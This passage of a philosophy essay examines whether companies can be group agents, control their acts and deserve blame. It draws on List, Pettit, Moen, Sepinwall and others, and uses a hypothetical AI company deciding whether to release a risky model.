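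Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, suspects that the argument is circular. Imagine that a television station asks three viewers about its schedule. Most want the Olympic diving to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, but most are against dropping *Game of Thrones* and most are against dropping *Mad Men*. The station has a problem, but no viewer has been irrational, because each majority is a different pair of viewers. The same is true at Tarn, where B and C accept P, A and C accept Q, and A and B accept R. Calling the committee's result irrational seems to assume that the committee is already a single thinker.

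Pettit can say that Tarn's committee, unlike the viewers, has a shared purpose. Each member intends that they pursue it together, so each has their own reason to avoid instructions that nobody could carry out. Townsend accepts that this might explain why the members feel pressure to be consistent, but doubts that they can respond to it as a group without already being a group agent. This doubt looks answerable, since three people can agree on a procedure as individuals, as a company's founders do when they sign its articles. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status as a person depends partly on whether other people recognise it as one.

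### Voting against one's own opinion

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, accepts the mathematics but denies that groups control their own views, because committee members know how their votes combine and can vote with that in mind. In Tarn's table, A thinks the safeguards hold but wants to stop the release. If A falsely votes against Q, the condition fails by two votes to one and the model is not released. A false vote against R would also work, and B and C could each block the release alone by voting against a condition they accept. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, concludes that members are responsible for what the group does because they control its views.

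Whoever sets the agenda has even more control. Given the opinions in the table, a direct vote on release would block it, while a vote on each of the three conditions would allow it. A chief executive who wants to launch therefore doesn't have to change anyone's mind if he can choose which vote to hold.

Moen also points out that tactical voting can lead a group to adopt a belief that all its members know to be false. Suppose A, B and C all know that the safeguards fail, but A and B vote that they work because a rival is about to launch. If we treat Tarn as a single believer, its mistake is puzzling, because it had the evidence. When we look at the members, we see that two of them lied. List and Pettit call members the group's "eyes and ears", but members, unlike eyes and ears, can deliberately misreport what they know to get a result they want.

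Pettit answers Moen in a footnote, saying that the members of a group agent "remain ultimately in charge" and that he never meant otherwise. This reply is fair but limited. Collectivists hold companies responsible in addition to their members, so showing that A should answer for the release does not show that Tarn should not. Moen also argues that if the members' beliefs and preferences explain everything the group does, we don't need to add another mind. Moen accepts that it may be convenient to predict a company's behaviour as if it were an agent, but calls this a useful fiction. List and Pettit think the agent is real if no account of the members could replace such predictions.

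It is also less clear than Moen suggests that A had an acceptable way to stop the release. Duijf and Van De Putte discuss an argument by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who hold a member responsible for a decision if another *eligible* action would have been a better way to avoid it. Voting "no" on every condition is the best way to avoid a release, even if A does not know how the others will vote. But a false vote may not be eligible, because if A's job is to report whether the safeguards work, a false report could mislead the engineers who rely on it. A could instead tell the others that nobody wants the release and ask them to stop, but only if the members see one another's answers in time.

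In a large company they may not. Tarn might drop the committee and give each condition to a separate team, with A's team testing Q, B's testing R and C's testing P. Each team honestly passes the condition it tested, while its head privately believes that another team's condition has failed. Tarn releases the model, though all three heads think this is a mistake. To stop the release by Moen's method, one of them would have to falsify a test result. List and Pettit's argument is more convincing here than in a small committee, because the teams' honest work produces the release. A sceptic can still blame whoever designed the process for not assigning anyone to review all three conditions together.

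Duijf and Van De Putte prove that if false voting is eligible, at least one member is responsible for any release under Tarn's original rule. The same holds for any *monotonic* rule, roughly one under which accepting a condition can only push the decision one way. Not all rules are monotonic. Suppose Tarn runs a public trial whenever some conditions pass and others fail. A vote against Q could then prevent or cause a trial, depending on the other votes, so a member who wants to avoid a trial has no obviously safe way to vote. Duijf and Van De Putte show that under some non-monotonic rules, nobody is responsible for the outcome even if everyone is free to lie.

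### When one founder decides

A single consistent person never faces a discursive dilemma. If Tarn adopts its founder's opinions, its views will be consistent whatever the other members think. This violates anonymity but satisfies the other three conditions of the theorem. A dictatorship avoids the problem that was supposed to require a group to form its own views, so the proof of autonomy does not apply to it.

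Moen thinks it obvious that a dictator's group has no attitudes beyond the dictator's. Pettit nearly agrees, allowing that such a group may not be a group agent but one individual who has gained power by getting others to pursue his desires. He sets the case aside because few organisations work this way. The case matters more for companies whose founders can overrule a committee or replace its members. If Tarn's founder has this power and insists on a release, an individualist can say that the founder made the decision and that he owes the public the duty not to endanger it.

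However, even a powerful founder may decide only the questions that reach him. Suppose three committees settle whether P, Q and R hold, and the founder releases any model that passes. The questions he has delegated can then produce the same dilemma as before, even though he could step in. Tarn may therefore have views of its own on some questions but not others. French's argument never depended on voting. If Tarn's rules recognise the founder's word as final, his decision is also Tarn's, although we may learn nothing about Tarn's reasons beyond what the founder had in mind.

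### Authorised voices and commitments

In "Five elements of group agency" (2025), Pettit gives voting a smaller role. His first element is the flexibility that the people on the beach lacked. The second is the *acquiescence* of members, who must knowingly, but not necessarily willingly, go along with what the group requires of them. A worker who took the job to avoid starvation therefore still counts as a member.

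Members go along with a *voice*. Pettit takes this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people can form a group agent by letting a spokesperson state its aims and beliefs. Because the members are ready to act on the spokesperson's words, he makes it true that the group believes something by saying so, rather than reporting what it already thinks. This authorised voice is the third element. The fourth is that people with no single spokesperson construct such a voice. Hobbes thought that they could do this by following the majority, but the discursive dilemma shows that a majority may contradict itself.

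Pettit's simplest remedy is a *straw vote*. Members vote on each question in turn, check the result against their earlier votes, and reconsider if they find a contradiction. Tarn's committee would accept P, Q and R, vote unanimously against release, notice the conflict, and have to withdraw one of the four answers. If no member changed their vote, Pettit says, the group would fail and might have to dissolve.

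Moen objects that the thinking in such a discussion takes place in the members' heads and that the outcome reflects their bargaining. List and Pettit must then choose between a mechanical rule, which can override the members' wishes but involves no thought, and a discussion, in which all the thought is the members'. A defender could reply that when the committee reconsiders, its members ask what Tarn can stand by, given what it has already said, rather than only what each of them believes, and that the answer may be something none of them would have said alone.

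The fifth element is *commitment*. People who don't do what they said they intended can say that they misread their own minds or that they changed them. In Pettit's terms, someone who *avows* an intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who *pledges* it gives up both. A company cannot use the first excuse, because its voice decides what it thinks. It can also make pledges, since it can see the advantage of being trusted. But Pettit holds that groups can pledge only intentions, because beliefs have to follow the evidence. Tarn can pledge to hold back any model that exceeds its limit, but not to go on believing that a model is safe.

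Pettit adds that companies take on some commitments by staying silent. If everyone expects companies to act peacefully and tell the truth, a company that doesn't object counts as having pledged to do so. One could argue that a norm against endangering the public works in the same way. That commitment would still not amount to a moral duty, because Pettit uses "commitment" as game theorists do, to mean staking something that one loses by breaking one's word. A company that kept its promises only to protect its reputation would be committed in this sense. Pettit calls such a group a person because of its role in social life, without implying that it has a person's moral status. It can be properly blamed only if it meets further conditions, including the ability to judge what is right and wrong.

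A founder can also be a company's authorised voice, so the theory does not exclude founder-led companies. When Tarn's founder promises to hold back dangerous models, the best test of whether the promise is the company's or only his own is what happens when he wants to break it. If the board and staff hold him to it, his own wishes cannot explain why the promise is kept. If everyone follows his new instructions, Pettit's description of an individual with many helpers fits better.

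Kwok and Li (2026), in *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, think that List and Pettit's theory counts against hierarchy more generally. List and Pettit assess an organisation's design by how well it forms true beliefs, whether its members have an incentive to act as the design requires, and how it distributes control. Drawing on sociology and organisational research, Kwok and Li argue that, by these standards, there is a non-accidental connection between being a good corporate agent and having an egalitarian structure. Their claim is about what makes a corporate agent good, so a strictly hierarchical company could still be an agent, though a worse one. A founder who decides everything plausibly hears only what his staff dare to tell him. But equal votes don't guarantee safety either. Tarn's committee of equals released a model that all three members opposed, and a head of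 safety with a veto could have stopped it.

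## Whether a company can tell right from wrong and act on it

Pettit's table-top robot notices fallen bottles and stands them upright, which is enough to make it an agent. If it knocked a bottle onto a child's foot, we might redesign it, but resenting it would make no sense. Dogs have more goals than the robot, and their owners do scold them. But Pettit points out in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that we scold a dog only to train it, whereas we blame a person because we expect them to understand the complaint. If a company is an agent only in the way a dog is, governments can still train it with fines, but nobody can properly blame it.

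### Pettit's conditions and List's

In 2007 Pettit named three conditions an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible, which means having what it takes to be a proper target of blame. The first, *value relevance*, is that the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. The second, *value judgment*, is that it has the understanding and evidence to judge its options. The third, *value sensitivity*, is that it has the control to choose as that judgment requires. Pettit has since compared conditions like these to the traditional catechism's grave matter, full knowledge of the guilt and full consent of the will.

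List also has three conditions, but he defines them differently. *Moral agency* is the capacity to make judgments about right and wrong and to act on them, so it overlaps with both value judgment and value sensitivity. *Relevant information* means that the agent has the facts it needs to judge its choices, or could reasonably get them. *Free choice* means that it has the necessary freedom and control. Treating information separately is useful because an agent that lacked the facts may be blameless only on that occasion, whereas an agent without moral agency is never open to blame.

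Companies clearly face moral choices, such as whether to put someone in charge of a ferry's safety. List thinks a company can learn about the side effects of its actions at least as well as an individual can. That seems right, as long as what the staff learn reaches the people who decide. Judgment and control are harder conditions to meet.

### How a company judges value

On List and Pettit's theory, a group forms a view when the body authorised to decide endorses a proposition put to it. The theory doesn't limit what the proposition can be about. Tarn's board can consider whether a model's safeguards work, and also whether it would be wrong to release a model that helps amateurs make a virus. If the board agrees that it would be wrong and the staff treat the matter as settled, Tarn has made a moral judgment in the same sense that it believes its safeguards work. The judgment may differ from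 the members' own, as can any view that a group reaches by voting.

Endorsement alone seems too little, since a board could adopt such a sentence on its lawyers' advice and never think of it again. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, takes a stricter test from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, under which a moral agent must be able to apply its principles to a wide range of situations and act on its moral reasons. Suppose that Tarn's next model can't help with viruses but can help someone shut down a power grid. If the committee sees that the board's earlier judgment bears on this case too, Tarn has some grasp of why the first release would have been wrong, but if the committee checks only for viruses, Tarn is just following a rule about them.

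A food company cannot excuse itself by saying that it is unable to judge whether selling toxic food is wrong, because it employs people who can tell that it is and has procedures for asking them. Pettit argues instead that the plea refutes itself, since the company would need the concepts of right and wrong to make it and would therefore have the ability it denied having. But someone can have a concept without being able to apply it. A colour-blind man can truthfully say that he cannot tell red from green, although he knows what both words mean.

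### Who controls what the employees do

A company can act only through its employees, and each of them controls their own body. When a Tarn engineer switches the model on, it is not obvious what control is left for Tarn.

Pettit's answer uses an idea he developed with the philosopher Frank Jackson. If water boils in a closed flask and the flask cracks, a particular molecule broke the glass, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programmed* for the crack, while the molecule *implemented* it. A company likewise arranges its posts, instructions, pay and supervision so that someone will switch the model on. If one engineer is ill, another will do it. Pettit thinks the company and the engineer can both be at fault, each for what they controlled, because the company made the act likely and the engineer could have refused.

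Sceptics object that molecules do not write one another's instructions. Tarn's managers designed the posts and hired the engineers, so the programming was as much the work of individuals as the switching on was. On this view, individuals have all the control there is. Jaegwon Kim argued similarly that if the brain fully causes our actions, the mind has no causal role left. List says that the replies to Kim also apply to companies. But someone can reject Kim's argument and still be a sceptic about companies, because employees, unlike brain cells, can answer for what they do. List replies that your actions would still be yours if a system that was itself an agent took over the work of your cerebellum. That is plausible as long as the system cooperates, but if it could refuse to let you walk, it would be less clear how far you were in control.

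List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, now prefers a different answer. He asks what made the difference to the outcome. Tarn's intention to release the model is a difference-making cause of the release if two things are true:

- Without the intention, other things being equal, Tarn would not have released the model.
- With the intention, Tarn would still have released it if the circumstances had been slightly different.

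The company's intention passes both tests. The engineer's willingness fails the first, because a colleague would have stepped in. If a large board had voted for release by a wide margin, no single vote would have passed the first test either.

Tarn's committee is a harder example, because any one of its members could have stopped the release by changing a single vote. List allows that in such cases the members' attitudes may make the difference as well as the company's, and says that the company needs only to be one of the causes. This is enough for a collectivist. However, the test cannot show that the members lack control when the vote is not close. List accepts that people who knowingly vote with a large majority can share responsibility for the result, although none of them made the difference. A sceptic can therefore say that Tarn's people control the release together, even if none of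 them controls it alone. List has established that a company's decisions can explain what happens in a way that no one employee's decisions do, and I think this is as much control as a group could have.

### Whether companies have free will

Ish Haji argued in 2006 that groups face an "uphill battle" to count as the ultimate originators of their acts. Kendy Hess, who made the fullest earlier defence of corporate free will in 2014, describes the worry that companies are "effectively puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces". Hess answered that a company acts freely when its actions come from its own sources of motivation, through mechanisms that respond to reasons. This view is compatibilist, meaning it holds that an act can be free even if earlier events made it inevitable.

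Many people think that freedom also requires the possibility of doing otherwise. According to List, Hess says little about this requirement, but List argues that companies meet it too. A firm considering a new market may have a past that allows it either to enter or to stay out, and social scientists describe it as having a real choice. One objection is that the laws of nature may fix everything the firm's employees do. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Imagine two copies of Tarn with the same policies, plans and records, whose staff differ in ways that don't affect Tarn's state as a company. One copy releases its model and the other waits. Someone who knew every detail about the staff could have predicted what each copy would do, but a description of the company alone leaves both outcomes open. List thinks that a company's freedom depends on what is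 possible at the company level, just as a description of a person's mind may leave open what a description of their brain settles.

List requires control as well as open options, so a release counts as free only if Tarn's intention made the difference to it. This is his answer to the worry that the staff's moods might seem to have decided the matter in this example, which looks more like luck than freedom. He admits that companies do not control the whole history that led to their choices, but nobody does, so nobody would be free if freedom required that. He also thinks that responsibility requires more than freedom, since chimpanzees probably have free will in his sense but lack the capacity for moral judgment.

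List's case depends on his view that companies really are agents, which Moen denies. Another difficulty is that the economic theory List cites as evidence of corporate agency describes companies as maximising expected profit. Such a company has many options, but it chooses among them only by expected profit.

### A company that can weigh only profit

People create companies for particular purposes, often to make money. If the purpose settles every decision, moral judgment can't change what a company does. Altner develops this worry with an imagined group he calls the *one-dimensional valuer*. The group has a defining aim, which it puts first whenever the aim conflicts with anything else, including moral reasons. It can still take account of promises, honesty and other people's needs, and it may act well when doing so doesn't interfere with its aim.

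Altner argues that any group whose defining aim is to maximise something non-moral comes under rational pressure to become like this. Suppose an oil company can drill in a desert, where the environmental risk is small, and off the coast of Brazil, where it is large. If the company's aim is just to make a profit, it can drill only in the desert. If its aim is to make as much profit as possible, and it would not have to pay for a spill, it has to drill in both places. Each time it held back for moral reasons, it would be acting irrationally, given its aim.

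Such a company seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It faces significant choices, can judge that drilling off Brazil is wrong, and controls whether it drills. Yet Altner thinks we should exempt it from full moral responsibility, because its moral judgments can never prevail when it matters. We could still call it greedy or cruel, and we could manage it with penalties, much as we might deal with a psychopath. He presents this as a theoretical possibility, so the argument applies to a real company only if profit overrides its moral judgments in this way.

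One reply is that companies can change their purposes, since shareholders could amend a company's charter so that it seeks profit except where this would wrong someone. Altner doubts that this always helps. A drug cartel could not adopt such an exception without dissolving itself. In other groups, Altner argues, members who dislike the aim tend to leave, and those who change it must act outside their roles, which produces a new agent. This is convincing about the cartel but not about most companies. Shareholders who amend a charter by its own procedure are acting within their roles, and we do not usually think that a person who gives up a ruling ambition has become someone else.

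Pettit also considers a carmaker that admits that hiding a fatal design flaw is wrong but says it has no means of making its employees act on this judgment. Pettit replies that if the company could set up the necessary monitoring, it already has the capacity to live up to the judgment. It may need time on the first or second occasion, but it has no excuse in the long run. The same holds for a company that has always put profit first but could decide to stop. Failing to respond to moral reasons does not excuse an agent that could respond to them. Pettit adds that blame is partly meant to get people to do better, and that it would lose its point if it lapsed whenever someone failed to use an ability they had.

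This reply works only if the company can reduce profit's influence on its decisions through its own procedures. If only a regulator or a new owner could do that, the capacity to reform belongs to them rather than to the company.

### Being open to address

Pettit calls a company *conversable* because it has an authorised voice and can make commitments. When we hold it responsible, we hold it to those commitments, spoken or tacit. On this account, an agent is fit for blame because it can give its word and keep it.

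In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm argue that moral relations with a company depend heavily on how it receives and answers complaints. They infer this from a case in April 2017, when David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured as he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline first blamed him, which made the public angrier. Drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, they set three conditions. Under the *Attitude Condition*, people must be able to resent the company itself (whether this requires the company to have feelings is a separate dispute). Under the *Address Condition*, expressing that resentment must be able to start a dialogue. Under the *Authority Condition*, the company must be able to recognise that other people are entitled to make demands on it, deliberate from their point of view, and respond by justifying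 itself or by making amends and changing its conduct.

In practice, the Address Condition requires that everyone, or someone representing them, have access to a forum such as a court, a complaints page or a newspaper, and that the company have a formal process for considering what people say there. If Tarn pays someone to read messages from worried members of the public but has no procedure for passing them to its release committee, those people are talking about Tarn rather than to it. Pettit emphasizes a company's ability to speak, which Tarn would still have because it could issue promises through its press office. This account also requires the ability to listen.

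Under the Authority Condition, it also matters why a company listens. A company that takes a complaint seriously only because it might lose customers has not recognised anyone's right to complain. Morrison and colleagues say that a company that always justifies itself by profit either cannot recognise other people's authority, and so is not a moral agent, or can but does not, and so is acting immorally.

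Their own example shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. ImpactCo, an imaginary charity, runs good schools in poor countries. When it learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils, it covers up the crime to protect its funding. Its culture puts the charity's survival first, and most of its members cannot imagine working any other way. Morrison and colleagues conclude that ImpactCo cannot recognise the children's authority and so is not a moral agent. This seems too generous to the charity, which understood that the crime was terrible and weighed justice for the children against its mission. If its trustees could have changed its priorities, Pettit's reply to the carmaker also applies to it.

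Secrecy raises a similar difficulty. Morrison and colleagues accept that a secret society is not a moral agent on their account, because outsiders cannot resent or address it. But secrecy would hardly excuse a society that was poisoning a reservoir, and a company should not be able to escape blame by closing its complaints office. A better test would be whether an organisation could open itself to complaints, rather than whether it has done so.

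List proposes to deal with incapable organisations before they do harm. Before receiving a charter or licence, a powerful group working where the stakes are high would have to show that it had procedures that made it fit to be held responsible. If the *Herald*'s owners lacked such procedures, they should never have been allowed to run a ferry service. A company's inability to tell right from wrong would not excuse it and would be a reason to refuse it a licence. If the authorities licensed it anyway and it put people in danger, the blame would fall on whoever founded it, ran it or let it operate.

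## Whether a company must be able to feel in order to be blamed

People who resent a company usually want something from it. If Tarn's model helps someone make a virus and people die, the bereaved will want Tarn to admit its part, pay compensation and change how it releases models. Tarn can do all of this. They may also want Tarn to feel terrible, which may be impossible for any company, even one that can tell right from wrong and act on it.

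### The argument from guilt

Amy Sepinwall, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, thinks that this makes a company the wrong target for blame. Her argument has three premises:

1. Only a being that can experience guilt is a proper target of blame.
2. Only a being with feelings can experience guilt.
3. Companies have no feelings.

In a handbook chapter on corporate wrongdoing, Sepinwall separates moral agency from blameworthiness. She argues that even if a company is a moral agent, it lacks the capacity for guilt that blameworthiness requires. This position grants collectivists more than most of their critics do. Tarn could therefore owe the public a duty not to endanger it, and could break that duty, but the blame would have to fall on human beings.

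The argument depends mostly on its first premise. In a short essay for INSEAD Knowledge, Sepinwall describes what reproach does to a person, including the sinking feeling in the stomach and the "internal cringe". Blame seems meant to produce these feelings. A driver might kill a child, apologise in the right words, pay whatever the parents ask and never drive again, but later tell a friend that he felt nothing at any point. The parents would think that their blame had not got through to him.

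*Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy, 2023) sets out a related objection from Thompson that does not mention consciousness. Thompson holds that guilt involves caring about people, and that a company's attitudes can be directed only at propositions. On this view, Tarn can believe that its release killed forty people, but it cannot care about any of them. One answer is that caring might consist in valuing people and acting accordingly, as when a company buys its workers safety equipment at the expense of its long-term profits. Thompson would presumably say that such a company is only acting as if it cares.

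Sepinwall does not want companies to escape punishment. In a 2021 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she says the state may not punish a human adult merely to deter others, because the person must first be guilty. In her view a company is not a moral person, so deterrence alone can justify punishing it. She doubts criminal law is the right tool, since it aims partly to make offenders feel their guilt. But she would let the state damage a company, for instance by barring it from public contracts, as an indirect way of punishing the senior managers whose project the company is.

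Shoemaker (2019) starts from an oil-rig disaster in the Gulf of Mexico that left eleven workers presumed dead. He takes the middle position that companies can seem blameworthy even though they are not proper targets of angry blame.

### Whether there is anything it is like to be a company

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. In a 2018 paper, "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?", List argued tentatively that there is nothing it is like to be a company. He drew on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system processes information as a single whole. The parts of a brain are densely connected, while a company's employees share only what they say and write to one another.

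Leffler notes in *Zombies Incorporated* that List does not rule out conscious groups in principle. Bryce Huebner, another philosopher who defends group minds, agrees that existing groups probably have no experiences. He suspects that experience may require much faster connections between people than are possible without enormous advances in technology.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, as materialists believe, then a large organisation arranged in the right way is probably conscious too. Leffler replies that if a theory implies that companies are conscious, that is a reason to reject it. This reply is rather hasty because, as Kenneth Silver has pointed out, we may be bad at imagining minds very unlike our own. Still, few collectivists base corporate blame on the claim that companies are conscious, and they would be unwise to do so because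 it is so speculative.

### A state that does the work of guilt

Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* that a company can be in a state with all the features of guilt that matter for being a responsible agent. They call this state a *moral equivalent* of guilt. On their account, a guilty person believes that she is to blame, keeps her attention on what she did, and regrets it. She is ready to accept reproach, make amends and change her ways. She does at least some of this because she did wrong, not because contrition will benefit her.

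Their example is Acme, an invented chemical company. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and a hasty internal investigation suggests that the charge is true. The board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, and begins an expensive cleanup. Some employees become more careful without deciding to, their colleagues encourage them, and care for the river becomes normal at Acme. All this could happen without anyone there feeling guilty or even believing that the company had done wrong.

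Björnsson and Hess admit that Acme may have adopted its policy of making amends partly to protect its reputation. But once the policy is in place, Acme can act on it directly when it finds that it is responsible, without further calculation. They compare this to human guilt, which may have evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, although a guilty person isn't thinking about its usefulness. The comparison works if Acme would follow the policy even when doing so was against its interests and nobody was watching. If managers dropped the policy whenever the public lost interest, Acme would only be protecting its reputation, as a cynic would claim.

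Björnsson and Hess need the premise that other mechanisms can do everything the feeling of guilt does for responsibility. This is plausible for motivation and attention, since a company can use promotions, penalties and policies to keep its staff thinking about the river, just as it does to keep them thinking about profit. It is less plausible for pain. They suggest that when a company tries to change its values, it comes into conflict with its own habits and commitments, and that this unwelcome disruption can satisfy the retributive side of indignation as well as pain can. But a new accounting system also causes unwelcome disruption, and that would not satisfy anyone who wanted Acme to suffer. Their better answer is that an agent with the right motives and attention is already a proper object of indignation, even if it feels no pain.

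Björnsson and Hess argue that if a company can have beliefs and desires because something in it plays their role, then it can have guilt in the same way. Sepinwall can reply that guilt is by nature a feeling, while believing that the river is polluted needn't feel like anything. Björnsson and Hess do not insist that Acme has real guilt, so they and Sepinwall disagree about whether blame requires the feeling or what the feeling makes people do.

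### Kantian agency without consciousness

In a 2018 paper, "Does the Machine Need a Ghost?", Kendy Hess argued that a company can be a moral agent by Kant's standards even though it has no experiences. A Kantian agent acts on principles that everyone could follow, gives itself those principles, and obeys them out of respect for the moral law. Tarn might refuse to release a model because it could not accept a world in which every company released models on such thin evidence. If Tarn's rules make that reason decisive, it seems to act on principle.

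Kant himself described respect for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason produces. Hess therefore has to say that what matters about respect is that it makes the moral law override an agent's other aims, and that a company's rules can do the same.

In her INSEAD essay, Sepinwall argues that even knowing right from wrong requires emotion. To judge an act, we have to imagine having it done to us, which we do by remembering how something similar felt. If she is right, Hess's Kantian company is impossible. But a company can draw on its employees' memories of being hurt, just as it can rely on them to tell it that selling toxic food is wrong.

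So Hess has a good answer to this more ambitious argument. That answer does not refute the argument from guilt, because the argument from guilt already allows that a company may be a moral agent. To refute it, Hess would also need the premise that any moral agent that breaks its duty without an excuse deserves blame, which Sepinwall denies.

### Guilt felt through members

Stephanie Collins accepts more of the objection than other collectivists do. In *I, Volkswagen*, she says that we do not hold robots blameworthy because they lack *moral self-awareness*, an awareness of their own wrongdoing. A company that merely functioned as if it felt guilty would be no more blameworthy than a robot. But in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, she argues that organisations can literally feel guilt, because their members can feel it for them.

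Collins holds that members are material parts of an organisation, as the engine and wheels are parts of a motorbike. An organisation gets some of its experiences from people performing their roles, much as a motorbike gets its colour from its parts. Suppose that Tarn's head of safety reads the hospital reports after the release and, in that role, feels sick with guilt over what Tarn has done. On Collins's view, that feeling is also Tarn's. If the head of safety felt guilty that evening about forgetting her son's birthday, the feeling would belong only to her.

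This would answer Sepinwall on her own terms, if it worked. But wholes do not inherit every property of their parts. A motorbike with red panels is red, but a motorbike whose parts each weigh less than ten kilos may weigh two hundred. Collins therefore has to show that feelings are more like colour than weight. It is hard to see how a feeling could have a second owner whose only awareness of it is the first owner's.

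Another problem, raised by Leffler, is that if companies felt shame and fear through their members, their suffering should matter as much as human suffering, yet we don't think it cruel to punish a company very harshly. Collins has a fair reply. The head of safety's distress matters, but we have already counted it as hers, and counting it again as Tarn's would add nothing.

Another problem with the view is that blaming Tarn may hurt someone who did what she could to prevent the harm. Tarn's head of safety may have voted against the release. If blame reaches the company by making her feel guilty, she suffers, while the chief executive may feel no guilt.

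### Blame as protest

Piovarchy rejects the first premise of the argument from guilt. On his *attributionist* account, an act is blameworthy if it expresses an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason. Imagine a company that fells part of the Amazon rainforest, poisons the groundwater and bribes officials. Its founders designed its procedures so that it cannot consider any reason to protect the environment at the expense of profit. The villagers who drink the water would hardly stop blaming the company if they learned this. They resent it because it knows that the poison will harm them and treats the harm as no reason to stop. A company that poisons a river because it does not know what its waste does, and has no reason to check, expresses no such judgment and is not to blame.

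Piovarchy sees blame as a form of protest in which people stand up for themselves or for other victims. A protest can make sense even if its target feels nothing. People blame the dead, and they blame wrongdoers who already feel as guilty as anyone could ask. He also points out that blame may stop for a different reason than the one that made it appropriate. For example, victims may stay angry until they see remorse, even though it was the wrongdoer's disregard that made them angry.

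The dead are weak evidence against Sepinwall, since they could feel guilt when they were alive. Psychopaths are a better test. They understand that stabbing someone causes pain, but they may not see this as a reason not to do it, and they feel no guilt afterwards. Attributionists blame them anyway, while many other philosophers excuse them. Anyone who excuses psychopaths will probably also excuse the logging company and Altner's one-dimensional valuer, which always puts its defining aim before moral reasons.

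Piovarchy's account seems to me the most promising of these replies, because it does not require a company to have anything like a feeling. It also fits how we ordinarily think about the families of Tarn's victims. Tarn may be unable to give them remorse if they want it, but if they are protesting that Tarn treated the danger to them as an acceptable risk, their complaint is true whatever Tarn feels. Sepinwall could reply that this is only harsh criticism and that blame requires more, in which case part of the dispute is about which practice should be called blame.

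### Companies as zombies

Piovarchy's argument still depends on companies making judgments, and Leffler denies that they do. Leffler thinks that companies resemble what philosophers call *zombies*, imagined beings that are physically just like people but have no experiences. Leffler's argument starts from our moral attitudes towards companies. We owe an important kind of concern to any agent whose psychology is like a human being's, but we do not owe it to companies, so they are not agents of that type.

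Leffler supports the claim about companies with two examples. In the first, a president must settle a wage dispute. The workers want higher pay as strongly as the companies want to invest, and nothing else depends on the outcome. Leffler thinks it obvious that the workers' desires matter more. In the second, a man drives a car that burns huge amounts of fuel and denies that the climate is changing. It would be monstrous to kill him for it, but we might reasonably shut down a coal company that did as much damage and spread the same falsehoods.

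*Zombies Incorporated* explains these attitudes by the absence of experience. Leffler also holds that a state is mental only if its owner could experience it, so companies have no beliefs, desires or judgments, only imitations of them. If that is right, the logging company never judged that the villagers' health was no reason to stop, and Acme never believed that it had polluted the river.

The examples do not support this last step. We can close a coal company without cruelty because closing it hurts only the people connected with it. To explain this, we need to assume only that the company has no feelings. Whether it also lacks beliefs depends on whether a belief must be something its owner could experience. Leffler has to defend the premise that it must, while List, Pettit, and Björnsson and Hess have to defend the functionalist view that a state is a belief if it plays the right part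 in guiding what an agent does. Sepinwall does not have to take a side, since her argument requires only that guilt is a feeling.

Leffler also concludes that the argument leaves corporate moral agency "mostly untouched". Imitations of belief and guilt might be enough to make a company an appropriate target of blame. Where a company lacks even these, Leffler recommends blaming it "bluffingly", as parents tell off a small child for eating a sweet that the child could not resist. The company may respond by setting up an office to review its past decisions. The prospect of such a response may be a good reason to express blame, but it does not show that the company deserves any.

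### What people say and feel about companies

Both sides appeal to how people ordinarily think about companies. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz studied this by asking people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. People readily accepted that a corporation could intend or want something, but they found it odd to say that it was feeling joy or pain. They also found it more natural to say that it regretted a decision than that it was feeling regret. The wording may explain part of this gap, since only the first phrase includes what the regret is about.

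Björnsson and Hess cite 2010 work by Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian, which found that people were somewhat willing to attribute experiences to companies, though how willing varied significantly between cultures. They also cite a 2013 paper by Mark Phelan and colleagues, according to which people who say such things may be talking about those who work at the company. Someone who says that Tarn is in agony over the deaths, for example, may be thinking of its chief executive.

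In their 2015 paper "Corporations are Cyborgs", Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found that people see companies as able to think but not to feel, and that companies provoke anger when they do wrong but little sympathy when they are the victims. In the same year, Mark Plitt and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read about the conduct of individuals and of companies. Their brains responded similarly to both, including in regions that people use to think about other minds. This does not show that companies have minds, or even that the readers were thinking about the companies rather than their managers.

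Rai and Diermeier's result counts against Sepinwall's account if she means it to describe how people actually blame. Many people seem to get angry at companies they believe cannot feel, so their anger does not depend on expecting the company to feel guilt. She can answer that this anger is a mistake, like getting angry at a table after stubbing a toe on it.

How much such findings bear on whether a company deserves blame depends on what makes an agent blameworthy. On most accounts, an agent is blameworthy because of facts about it that hold whether or not anyone reacts, so a survey can show what people believe about those facts but not whether they are right. On a *response-dependent* account, which some philosophers find in P. F. Strawson's work, to be responsible is to be the kind of agent that people with properly trained reactions would hold responsible. Evidence about reactions would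 then matter more, but average reactions would not be enough. Researchers would have to find out whether people are still angry at Tarn once they know which managers approved the release and have thought about whether Tarn can feel anything.

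## How far frontier AI companies meet the conditions

Tarn is easy to judge because it is hypothetical and the example specifies its rules and minutes. Outsiders know real frontier AI companies mostly from their published policies, their executives' announcements and what their employees tell reporters. The evidence is fullest for OpenAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and xAI (founded by Elon Musk) are useful comparisons because each distributes power differently.

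### Who decides on a release

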